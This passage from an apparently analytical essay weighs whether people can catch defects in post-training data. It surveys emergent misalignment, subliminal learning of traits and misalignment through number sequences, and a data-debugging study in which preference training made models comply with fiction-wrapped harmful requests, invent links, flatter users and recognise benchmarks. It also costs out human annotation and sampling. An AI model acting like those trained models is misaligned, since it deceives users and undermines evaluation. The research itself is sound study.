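Most of this evidence therefore concerns synthetic data, and honest demonstrations written by people, with occasional mistakes, may carry less risk. But the results also make it harder to predict a model's behaviour from reading its training data. A story about a poisoner may have little effect as a story, yet cause misalignment when a model rewrites it as an assistant's answers. Someone filtering the data by subject would treat both versions the same way.

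Reported rates of emergent misalignment also depend on how researchers measure it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts from outside the training fields and reports misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases for models trained on narrow medical data, 34.5% for financial data and 27.3% for sports data. In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one fixed set of answers with different judge models and cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also note that many studies use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten.

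Gupta and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one about excrement. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% respectively were judged misaligned. They treat these rates as a baseline that other studies should allow for, which is a fair criticism of studies that report low rates. The baseline probably doesn't explain the rates around 30%, although the judging methods differ. It also doesn't help the case for inspection, because if the misaligned answers are real, harmless but odd data can cause some of the same behaviour, and someone reading the data would have had even less reason to remove it.

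Developers may be able to correct misalignment with little data once they find it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But the researchers had to question the trained model to find out that it was misaligned.

### Signals outside the meaning of the text

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes training data in which a reader has nothing to notice, unlike wrong car advice, which a mechanic can recognise. The researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". A program discarded anything that didn't fit a strict number format. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences. When asked about its favourite animal, the student chose owls substantially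 more often than before. The researchers compared it with a control student trained on numbers from a model that had not been told to love owls.

The method also worked for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code or mathematical reasoning instead of number sequences. In another version, the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers kept only its reasoning that reached correct answers and contained nothing misaligned, but the student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Number sequences passed on misalignment too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

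Cloud and colleagues read many examples from the data themselves and saw no sign of the traits. They also asked language models to classify the data, and tried showing a model the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. Neither method detected the traits reliably, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for, as an ordinary inspector would not.

The best evidence that the signal isn't hidden meaning is that it can fail to affect a student built on a different model from the teacher. Numbers written by a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student built on the same model, but not one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers contained an obscure reference to owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to pick it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting point.

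Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. If a student and teacher began as the same model, one sufficiently small step of training the student to copy the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

A toy model shows the idea. Suppose a model has two internal numbers, a and b, both initially 0:

liking for owls = b

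answer to a number task = a + b

Training a teacher to like owls raises its b to 1, which also changes its answer on the number task from 0 to 1. A student that starts with a and b at 0 then trains to copy that answer. Both numbers contribute equally to the answer, so training raises them equally, and the student reaches the teacher's answer of 1 when each is at 0.5. Its liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.5, although its training data contained only the answer to a number task.

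Now suppose the student is a different model, whose answer to the number task is a − b. Copying the same answer raises a to 0.5 and lowers b to −0.5, so its liking for owls falls. The number 1 carried information about owls only for a model whose two abilities were connected in the same way.

A real model has billions of internal numbers, and training takes many steps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee how much of a trait will transfer. The experiments show that the amount can be substantial. The effect also occurs outside language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network to copy a teacher's outputs, without using images of digits or the outputs that name a digit. The student still learned to recognise handwritten digits.

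Because the effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, there is no reason to expect human writing to carry this kind of signal. But annotators who secretly paste in answers from a developer's own chatbot could introduce it. The Qwen and DeepSeek models that wrote many of Dolci's answers have different base models from Olmo, so those answers should mostly not pass the signal on to it. The risk is greater when a developer trains a new model on its predecessor's answers, as OpenAI did before it found the goblins, if both models come from the same base. Filtering those answers for quality would not help, because even correct and well-written answers can carry the signal.

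### Reading the data through the model

Developers may be able to build tools that detect what human readers can't. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire says its method can predict the effects of preference data before training and trace them to particular examples. Goodfire sells the method as part of its model-design platform, Silico, so it has an interest in the results. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) gives the full account.

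Their main test used the 259,922 preference pairs in one version of Dolci. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's demonstrations, then ran the preference pairs through that model and used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from its internal state. These features come from the model that is about to be trained, whereas *What's In My Human Feedback?* used text embeddings. The researchers sorted features that tended to be active together into 814 groups, and a language model described the rough concept each group seemed to represent, such as refusal or religious practice.

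The method then sorts the pairs into 512 clusters by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer won. This keeps the test from being circular. If the clusters already separated pairs in which the refusal won from pairs in which it lost, finding a preference within a cluster would prove nothing. For each concept and cluster, the researchers calculate

lean = (average of winner − loser inside the cluster) − (the same average outside it)

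where "winner − loser" measures how much more of the concept's features are active in the winning answer.

In an invented cluster of 400 pairs about dangerous requests, only the winner refuses in 100 pairs and only the loser refuses in 260. If refusal counts as a single feature, its average inside the cluster is (100 − 260) / 400, or −0.40. If the average elsewhere is +0.05, the lean is the difference, −0.45, and the researchers would expect training to reduce refusals of such requests. Subtracting the outside average removes patterns that hold everywhere, such as winners being longer and so containing more of most concepts. The researchers also split the dataset in half and kept only the leans that had the same sign in both halves.

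To check the predictions, they trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and compared its answers to Dolci prompts before and after. The predicted changes in concepts accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from a type of prompt and predicts how answers to it will change, did worse (R² = 0.58). Many of these prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

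The 0.9 is impressive, but it measures something narrower than whether reading data shows what a model will learn. Bhalla and colleagues tested the model on prompts from the dataset it had trained on, and they measured the changes with the same kind of features they had used to predict them. The result shows that the method can detect a tendency across many examples, which is where ordinary reading is weakest. It doesn't show that the method would have predicted bank robbery from advice about cars, and they didn't test it on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for owls.

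### What the instrument found in Dolci

The most important finding was that the model complied with more harmful requests on standard safety tests after DPO. The same happened with two sizes of Olmo model, and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the older Tülu 3 pairs. In one group of pairs, the user wraps a harmful request in fiction, and the winning answer plays along while the losing answer refuses. One of these prompts asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. Goodfire gives the example of a user who says he is writing a thriller and asks how a character modified a pistol to fire automatically. The model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards.

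Dolci's labels may have rewarded compliance without anyone intending it. Some of them simply favour the stronger model's answer, so if the weaker model refused more often, they would have rewarded compliance without anyone judging the request. Bhalla and colleagues did not test this explanation. The training also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests, so removing every pair in which compliance won might bring back needless refusals.

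The version that starts from prompts revealed stranger habits. Training led the model to add more links when users asked for help on sensitive topics, and almost all of those links were invented. The model also praised users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics, although general tests of flattery showed little change. It got better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, which could make its scores less trustworthy. In another group of response pairs, the user asks for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the vivid story is preferred to the polite refusal.

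A person could have spotted most of these problems, including the fish stories, by reading the right few hundred pairs. The instrument showed which pairs to read and what their labels tended to favour, so in these cases it made human inspection more useful but did not replace it.

### What it could not repair

Finding a problem in the data doesn't mean that developers can remove it. Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs. They filtered out examples or individual words, and they tried changing the model's internal state during training. They also added instructions to the training prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model would have less reason to produce it when nobody asked. The most successful repair was a correction to the reward:

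corrected reward = reward − λ × score for the unwanted concept

The formula resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed for flattery, but its score comes from the model's internal state. Reversing the sign makes it reward a concept instead. The researchers used it to make models refuse more harmful requests while keeping much of the general improvement from DPO. This worked fairly consistently in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

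Their repairs were much less effective against the habits tied to particular prompts. Of the four they tried to fix, only the invented links were reduced by a statistically reliable amount, and only partly. Average scores for flattery about physics, the fan fiction and recognising benchmarks also fell, but those changes could have been due to chance.

The fan fiction case shows why deleting bad examples may not be enough. The researchers removed the offending preference pairs with a text search, but DPO still made the behaviour more common. They then found many more similar examples in the demonstrations used earlier in training. They suspect that ordinary fan fiction in the preference pairs strengthened what the model had already learned from those demonstrations. Someone who inspected only the cleaned pairs could have correctly approved them without predicting how the model would behave.

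Flattery raised a similar problem. The model already scored high on tests of flattery before it saw any preference pairs, and a stronger correction lowered its general ability without bringing flattery below that starting level. The researchers also had trouble changing style precisely. When they tried to reduce bold text, they often reduced tables and emojis too. They attribute both problems largely to their method's simplifying assumption that a reward is a sum of separate concepts that developers can adjust one at a time.

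### A planted defect, but not a blind test

Bhalla and colleagues also planted defects. In one test, they rewrote about 5% of the demonstrations so that the answers mentioned goblins, and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which the preferred answer mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of standard tasks. All four repairs they tested substantially reduced this rate.

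The experiment is good evidence that the method can fix a known defect, but it doesn't show that someone who knew nothing about the goblins would have discovered them. Goodfire presents it as proof that the method can both find and fix a known defect. However, the researchers built their goblin detector from a separate set of examples with and without goblins, so they had chosen in advance what it would detect. The detector identified goblin answers perfectly in a test on 200 prompts, but a search for the word might have done the same.

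Cloud and his colleagues' manual search has the opposite weakness as a test of inspection. It used a defect that may be impossible to see, so it can't show how well people detect ordinary ones. A fair test would plant several kinds of defect and give the data to readers who don't know what is wrong, or whether anything is:

| Defect to plant | Example | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| A lean across many pairs | Answers that mention sustainability usually lose | Mostly reasonable labels |
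| A lesson that spreads | Subtly wrong advice about cars | Some errors, if she knows cars |
| A signal outside the meaning | Numbers from an owl-loving model | Ordinary numbers |

The organisers would first train a model on each altered dataset to confirm that the defect changed its behaviour, because a reader who missed a defect with no effect might have been right that it didn't matter. They would also hand out unaltered datasets to count false alarms. Before seeing any results, readers would write down what they expected a model to learn. One group would work unaided and another would use an instrument, with equal time for both.

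Suppose readers examine 20 datasets altered to contain a defect and 20 untouched ones, and flag 14 of the altered datasets and 8 of the untouched ones. They have caught 70% of the defects but also flagged 40% of the sound datasets. If one dataset in ten has a serious defect in practice, a flagged dataset has only a 16% chance of being defective. The share of defects caught doesn't show by itself whether readers can tell defective datasets from sound ones, because flagging every dataset would catch every defect.

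The choice of defects could easily decide the result. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines how easily researchers can find a planted behaviour by reading a model's internal state. In one comparison, models trained on regenerated data were consistently harder to read than models trained on the original data, although the intended behaviour was the same. A company that planted its own defects might therefore unintentionally choose the kind its instrument detects most easily. An outside group should plant them, using several methods.

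The test should also include a third group that, instead of reading each dataset, trains a small model on it and questions the model. Dolci's developers already compared sources this way. This method could reveal emergent misalignment, and also subliminal learning if the small model shared a base with the teacher. A reader would probably miss both. The group would still find only the behaviours that somebody thought to ask about, and the fish stories suggest that a reader with a good instrument might be better at finding the others.

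## How the cost of human attention compares with the size of the corpora

Even a reader who could recognise every defect would have to read the data to find them, and post-training datasets have grown about a thousandfold since 2023. Lambert gives rough sizes for three public collections. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, has 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens. Tülu 3 has about 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of reasoning traces, has about 10 billion.

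Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 both have over a million examples, but OpenThoughts 3 has far more tokens, mostly because its answers are longer. An average example is roughly 190 tokens long in Alpaca, 500 in Tülu 3 and 10,000 in OpenThoughts 3. Dolci Think, the training data for Olmo 3's reasoning models, has 2.27 million demonstrations. If they are about as long as those in OpenThoughts 3, they contain around 20 billion tokens.

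Models wrote most of these answers, though the human share used to be much higher. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and more than a million comparisons from annotators. A year later, Nvidia said that models had generated over 98% of the data it used to align Nemotron-4 340B, and that annotators had supplied about 20,000 examples.

### The price of reading everything

A token is about 0.75 of an English word, so a steady reader who covers about 250 words a minute reads about 20,000 tokens an hour. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* reports that Mercor says it pays its experts an average of $95 an hour.

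| Collection | Tokens | Reading time | Cost at $95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 10 million | 500 hours | $47,500 |
| Tülu 3 | 500 million | 25,000 hours | $2.4 million |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 10 billion | 500,000 hours | $47.5 million |

One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to do 500,000 hours of work. The data industry could do this much work, though no research team could alone. Mercor pays its contractors about $4 million a day. At $95 an hour, that would cover all of OpenThoughts 3 in about 12 days.

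A developer would pay more than the wages. According to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, so $47.5 million in wages would mean a bill of $68 million to $79 million.

Developers already spend far more than that on human data, though nobody has published a reliable total. Dzieza and Field (2025), in *Feeding the machine*, report rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, a recruiting firm's blog post, cites TIME magazine's figure of roughly $1 billion a year per leading developer. Splitting $10 billion among five companies would give $2 billion each, about twice that figure. By either estimate, paying people to read OpenThoughts 3 once would cost less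 than a tenth of one developer's annual budget for human data.

The data companies' revenues make totals in the billions plausible. Fortune (2025) reports that Scale AI's revenue was $870 million in 2024 and was expected to reach $2 billion in 2025. In July 2026, Mercor's chief executive claimed annualised revenue of $2 billion, double the rate four months earlier. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that annualised revenue at Handshake, a former job site for graduates, was nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. Annualised figures assume that a recent month's revenue will repeat all year, and some of these companies' revenue comes from customers that don't build leading models.

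Computing costs far more than human data does. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If it also spent $1 billion a year on human data, the six-month total would be about 6% of the computing bill. The comparison is rough because the computing bill includes serving customers as well as training. Still, a developer that spends this much could afford to have somebody read every demonstration once.

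### Why judging costs more than reading

Judging a text takes longer than reading it. A person can read a proof at 250 words a minute and miss a false step. To judge the proof, she has to check its steps and perhaps look something up. Wen and colleagues' annotators spent about nine minutes on each short program, which would have taken perhaps a minute to read, and they still approved many wrong ones.

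Developers also pay for several judgements of the same example. *Post-training an LLM with human data* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small project that Prolific, a company that recruits people for such tasks, ran to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to answer like a helpful pirate. For the demonstrations, ten people rewrote 100 draft answers, at an estimated two minutes per answer and about £15 an hour, or 50 pence an answer. For the preference pairs, 250 people judged 1,000 pairs, with five judgements per pair. They averaged 11 minutes each, or 33 seconds per judgement and 2.75 minutes per pair.

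Ordinary attention for a simple task seems easy to buy. The whole set of judgements took 2 hours and 22 minutes to collect, and Prolific says recruitment was never the bottleneck. Prolific has an interest in saying this because it sells the service, but its pool had about 165,000 people who met the requirements.

Prolific then kept only the pairs on which at least four of the five annotators agreed. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The filter would discard 44% of the pairs, and 94% of the remaining labels would be right, up from 70% with a single annotator. This would take about nine judgements per surviving pair. But if a shared bias leads each annotator to choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, 79% of the surviving labels would be wrong, and the developer would have paid for five judgements per pair to get less accurate labels than a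 single annotator would give.

Judging costs more than reading or writing even when a model does it. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had one model write conversations, each with two candidate final answers, and a larger model choose between them. Writing the conversations for their helpfulness dataset cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67, or 98.5% of the total. They had the judge compare each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and took the majority verdict. On average, the judge read about 280 tokens per comparison and wrote about 390, mostly reasoning about the choice.

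When people do the checking, the extra cost can put a large dataset out of reach. If checking a reasoning trace properly takes ten times as long as reading it, and a developer wants five independent judgements of each trace, OpenThoughts 3 would need 25 million hours of work, at a cost of about $2.4 billion in wages. Mercor's contractors would need more than a year and a half to do it, working on nothing else. The multipliers are guesses, and short chat answers need less checking than mathematics, but even a single careful judgement of each trace would cost $475 million.

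### Answers that do not exist yet

People cannot read a reinforcement learning run's answers in advance, however large the budget, because the model writes them during the run. Each update changes the model, so it cannot write the thousandth batch until it has gone through the previous 999 updates.

One long Olmo 3 run lasted 2,300 steps, so if developers had paused for a day after each step, it would have taken more than six years. If a model makes eight attempts at each of 100,000 prompts, and an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, a single pass produces 8 billion tokens, which would take 400,000 hours to read.

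Using only answers written beforehand would avoid this, but it has its own drawback. A model that learns from another writer's answers practises continuing that writer's text, but in use it has to continue its own. One odd word puts it in a position that the examples never covered, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Lambert explains the problem with a result from imitation learning. When the learner only copies a teacher, the total error can grow with the square of an answer's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the error. When the teacher corrects the learner's own attempts, the error can grow in proportion to length instead. He treats this as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee.

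On-policy distillation, a newer method, uses the same idea. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores it token by token. Lambert names several recent models trained this way, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5. People can't read these answers beforehand either, and the feedback is a long series of numbers that would mean little to them.

People can inspect the list of prompts, the checks and the rubrics before a training run. During the run they can read samples of the answers and stop if something looks wrong. But a clean sample from the first day is weak evidence about answers on the last day, because training may have made a rare behavior common by then.

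### What a fixed budget buys

A developer who can't have people judge everything must choose between a few human judgements and many from a model. Most comparisons of human and synthetic data use equal numbers of examples, so they don't account for the difference in price. Banerjee and colleagues compared what the same money would buy. They priced a human preference pair at $1.30 and a synthetic one at $0.0102 for helpfulness, a ratio of about 127 to 1. For summaries, a synthetic pair cost $0.0194.

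| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model first learned to imitate the winning answers in a set of pairs, then went through direct preference optimisation on the same pairs. A judge model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with reference answers that people had preferred. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

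The synthetic pairs produced most of their improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. The Llama and Qwen models then levelled off, while the Olmo model got worse, with its win rate falling from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget. Nvidia's HelpSteer3, the main human source, barely changed any model's helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

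Ten thousand human pairs cost $13,000, while about the same number of synthetic pairs cost $100. For Llama and Qwen, the human pairs produced better results than any of the synthetic sets, including sets almost ten times as large. The human data was therefore more effective per pair for those two models, but it did worse at equal budgets because it was so expensive.

Human data did worse on summarising. The human pairs, which compare summaries of Reddit posts, never matched the synthetic ones on any of the three models. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic pairs and 59% with $13,000 of human pairs. Qwen could already summarise, but training on 230 human pairs cut its win rate from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. With 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600, it reached 53%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can disrupt an existing skill before there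 is enough data to improve it.

Synthetic pairs are so much cheaper than human ones that when 90% of the budget goes to human data, the remaining 10% still buys 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. The researchers therefore spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs when mixing the two sources. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone. Llama's win rate on summaries, for example, was between 52% and 56% with the mixtures, lower than with either source alone.

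That seems to conflict with Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences*, where mixtures of human and model labels beat either kind alone. But Miranda's group chose which pairs to send to people, while Banerjee's combined separate datasets according to a spending ratio. A spending ratio doesn't account for the fact that a doctor's judgement is worth more on a difficult medical question than on a request for a birthday poem. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data would do better.

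One human source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), made models worse. It infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and models from all three families scored lower after training on it than before. The researchers tried keeping only four question-and-answer forums, only pairs with a large difference in score and only one pair per post, but none of this closed the gap. Votes also reward jokes and visibility, and a forum comment isn't written like an assistant's answer. LIMA selected its Reddit stories by hand for much the same reason. SHP is hardly "human-annotated", since nobody asked the voters which comment was more helpful, but a developer looking for data with that label could have chosen it.

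### How far the comparison holds

The models were small, and the model that wrote the synthetic conversations had only 8 billion parameters. Stronger models for writing and judging might have raised the level at which the synthetic data stopped helping, or reached the same level at a different price. Larger models might also respond differently to the same human data. The researchers acknowledge these limits.

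A bigger concern is that one model supplied the synthetic preference labels and another picked the winner. The two came from different developers, but judge models share some biases that people don't, such as favoring flattery. Training on one model's preferences may therefore give an unearned advantage when another model is the judge.

Two of the study's authors judged 50 comparisons per task to check the referee. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the referee 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so matching them there is an easy standard to meet. With 50 comparisons, each of these figures has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

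The referee's instructions may also have favoured the synthetic summaries. The referee had to reject summaries that were longer than the post or contained stray commentary before it considered accuracy. Models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, and those trained on synthetic ones wrote 92. The human-trained models may therefore have lost some comparisons because of length and tidiness. A developer who cares about those qualities might not mind, but the result would then be weak evidence about the summaries' accuracy.

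On helpfulness, the synthetic conversations also had the advantage of resembling the test. Banerjee and colleagues modelled them on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which also supplied the test prompts, and filtered them to similar lengths. They matched HelpSteer3 to the test less closely, by keeping only its general-topic examples. Resemblance can't fully explain the result, because human pairs from HH-RLHF itself did worse than HelpSteer3. A win rate also doesn't measure correctness on either task. Raghavendra and colleagues' judge model overwhelmingly preferred chatty answers from a model that got most of its school mathematics wrong.

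The human price of $1.30 per pair could be too high or too low. It comes from an Anthropic project in which crowd workers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model, a different task from choosing between two answers. Prolific's annotators, paid no more than £15 an hour, cost at most 14 pence per judgement before fees. If a human pair cost $0.20, the 10,000 pairs would cost $2,000 instead of $13,000. But HelpSteer3's examples average 1,052 tokens, so paying an expert $95 an hour just to read them would cost $5 per example. The researchers' conclusions held at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but the plausible range is much wider.

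The synthetic price is also incomplete. It covers running the two models but not making them, which includes the human data used in their own post-training. If that human data cost $1 million, charging all of it to this one dataset of 105,128 pairs would add $9.51 per pair, making a synthetic pair several times as expensive as a human one. Spreading it over a thousand such datasets would add about a cent per pair. A developer who downloads both models free is right to ignore this cost. But the low synthetic price doesn't show that the industry could stop paying annotators, because someone has to pay for the human data that the next generator and judge are trained on.

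Even with these objections, human pairs are too expensive to beat synthetic data at $100. The case for starting with synthetic data on a small budget is strong, at least for the manner of an answer. The ranking at larger budgets is much less certain, because it depends on the referee, the task and a price estimate that could be wrong by a factor of five.

### Reading a sample

A developer who can't afford to judge a whole corpus can still judge a random part of it. If a defect appears in a fraction p of the examples, the chance that n randomly chosen examples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reader needs that number to be no more than 0.05:

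n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

A reader needs to check about 300 examples to find a defect that occurs in one example out of 100, and about 30,000 to find one that occurs in one out of 10,000. These numbers are nearly the same for a corpus of a million examples as for one of a hundred million, because the sample is a small part of either.

Reading 30,000 examples of Tülu's average length would take 750 hours and cost about $71,000. Reading the same number of examples as long as OpenThoughts 3's traces would take 15,000 hours and cost $1.4 million, and checking them at a tenth of reading speed would cost about $14 million. A leading developer could afford any of these sums, and a university group could afford the first.

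Common faults take much less reading to catch. When the Olmo model in Banerjee and colleagues' study got worse, the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. At the higher rate, someone reading 17 answers would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that broke off. The researchers propose tracking this rate as an easily measured warning sign, though they caution that a flat rate doesn't prove further training is safe.

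Finding one example is often not enough to recognize a problem. Some of the prompt types behind the odd habits linked to Dolci made up about 0.1% of its preference pairs. A sample of 3,000 pairs would probably include one, but a single pair in which a vivid story is preferred to a polite refusal looks like a matter of taste. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten, a reader would need to go through about 15,700 pairs, or 6% of the dataset.

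A corpus can also contain many bad examples even when a sample from it has none. If a reader finds no defects in 30,000 examples, she can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below one in 10,000, which still allows up to 100 defective examples in a corpus of a million. To be 95% sure of finding one particular bad example, she would have to read 95% of the corpus.

All of this presumes that she recognises the defect when she sees it. If she recognises it only a fraction r of the time, the formula becomes

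n ≈ 3 / (p × r)

A reader who notices half of the cases needs 60,000 examples instead of 30,000. One who can't see the defect, like the people who looked through number sequences for a love of owls, won't find it in a sample of any size. A reader who wrongly flags one sound example in 100 will get about 300 false alarms and three real cases from a sample of 30,000, and somebody has to tell them apart.

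Searching before reading can reduce the work. If a program picks out a group of examples in which the defect appears once in 100 instead of once in 10,000, the reader needs to read 300 examples from that group. This helps only with defects that the search picks up, and a developer who searches only for known defects will miss the others, so part of the reading time should still go to examples chosen at random.

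### What can grow with the data

Writing by hand is the most expensive option on these figures. A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words. Even at a fast 1,000 words an hour, a million traces would take 7.5 million hours and cost over $700 million in wages, which is most of the annual amount that Lu's figure implies for a leading developer. By contrast, people could rewrite a million short answers at Prolific's 50 pence each for £500,000 before fees, provided the task needed no expertise.

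Rubrics and automatic checks cost less because each one can be reused for every answer to its prompt. At two hours each, rubrics for 100,000 prompts would take 200,000 hours, or $19 million in expert wages. The developer would also have to pay people to read some of the answers and catch faults that the rubrics don't cover.

Spending on people is rising quickly, but it would have to rise extremely fast to keep pace with the corpora. OpenThoughts 3 has a thousand times as many tokens as Alpaca, which came out about two years earlier. A budget that doubled every four months, as Mercor's revenue recently did, would grow only 64-fold in that time. If reasoning corpora grow another tenfold, to 100 billion tokens, paying people to read everything once would cost $475 million, and paying them to judge every trace carefully once would cost about $4.75 billion. If the extra tokens came from more traces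 of the same length, a random sample of 30,000 traces would cost the same as it does now.
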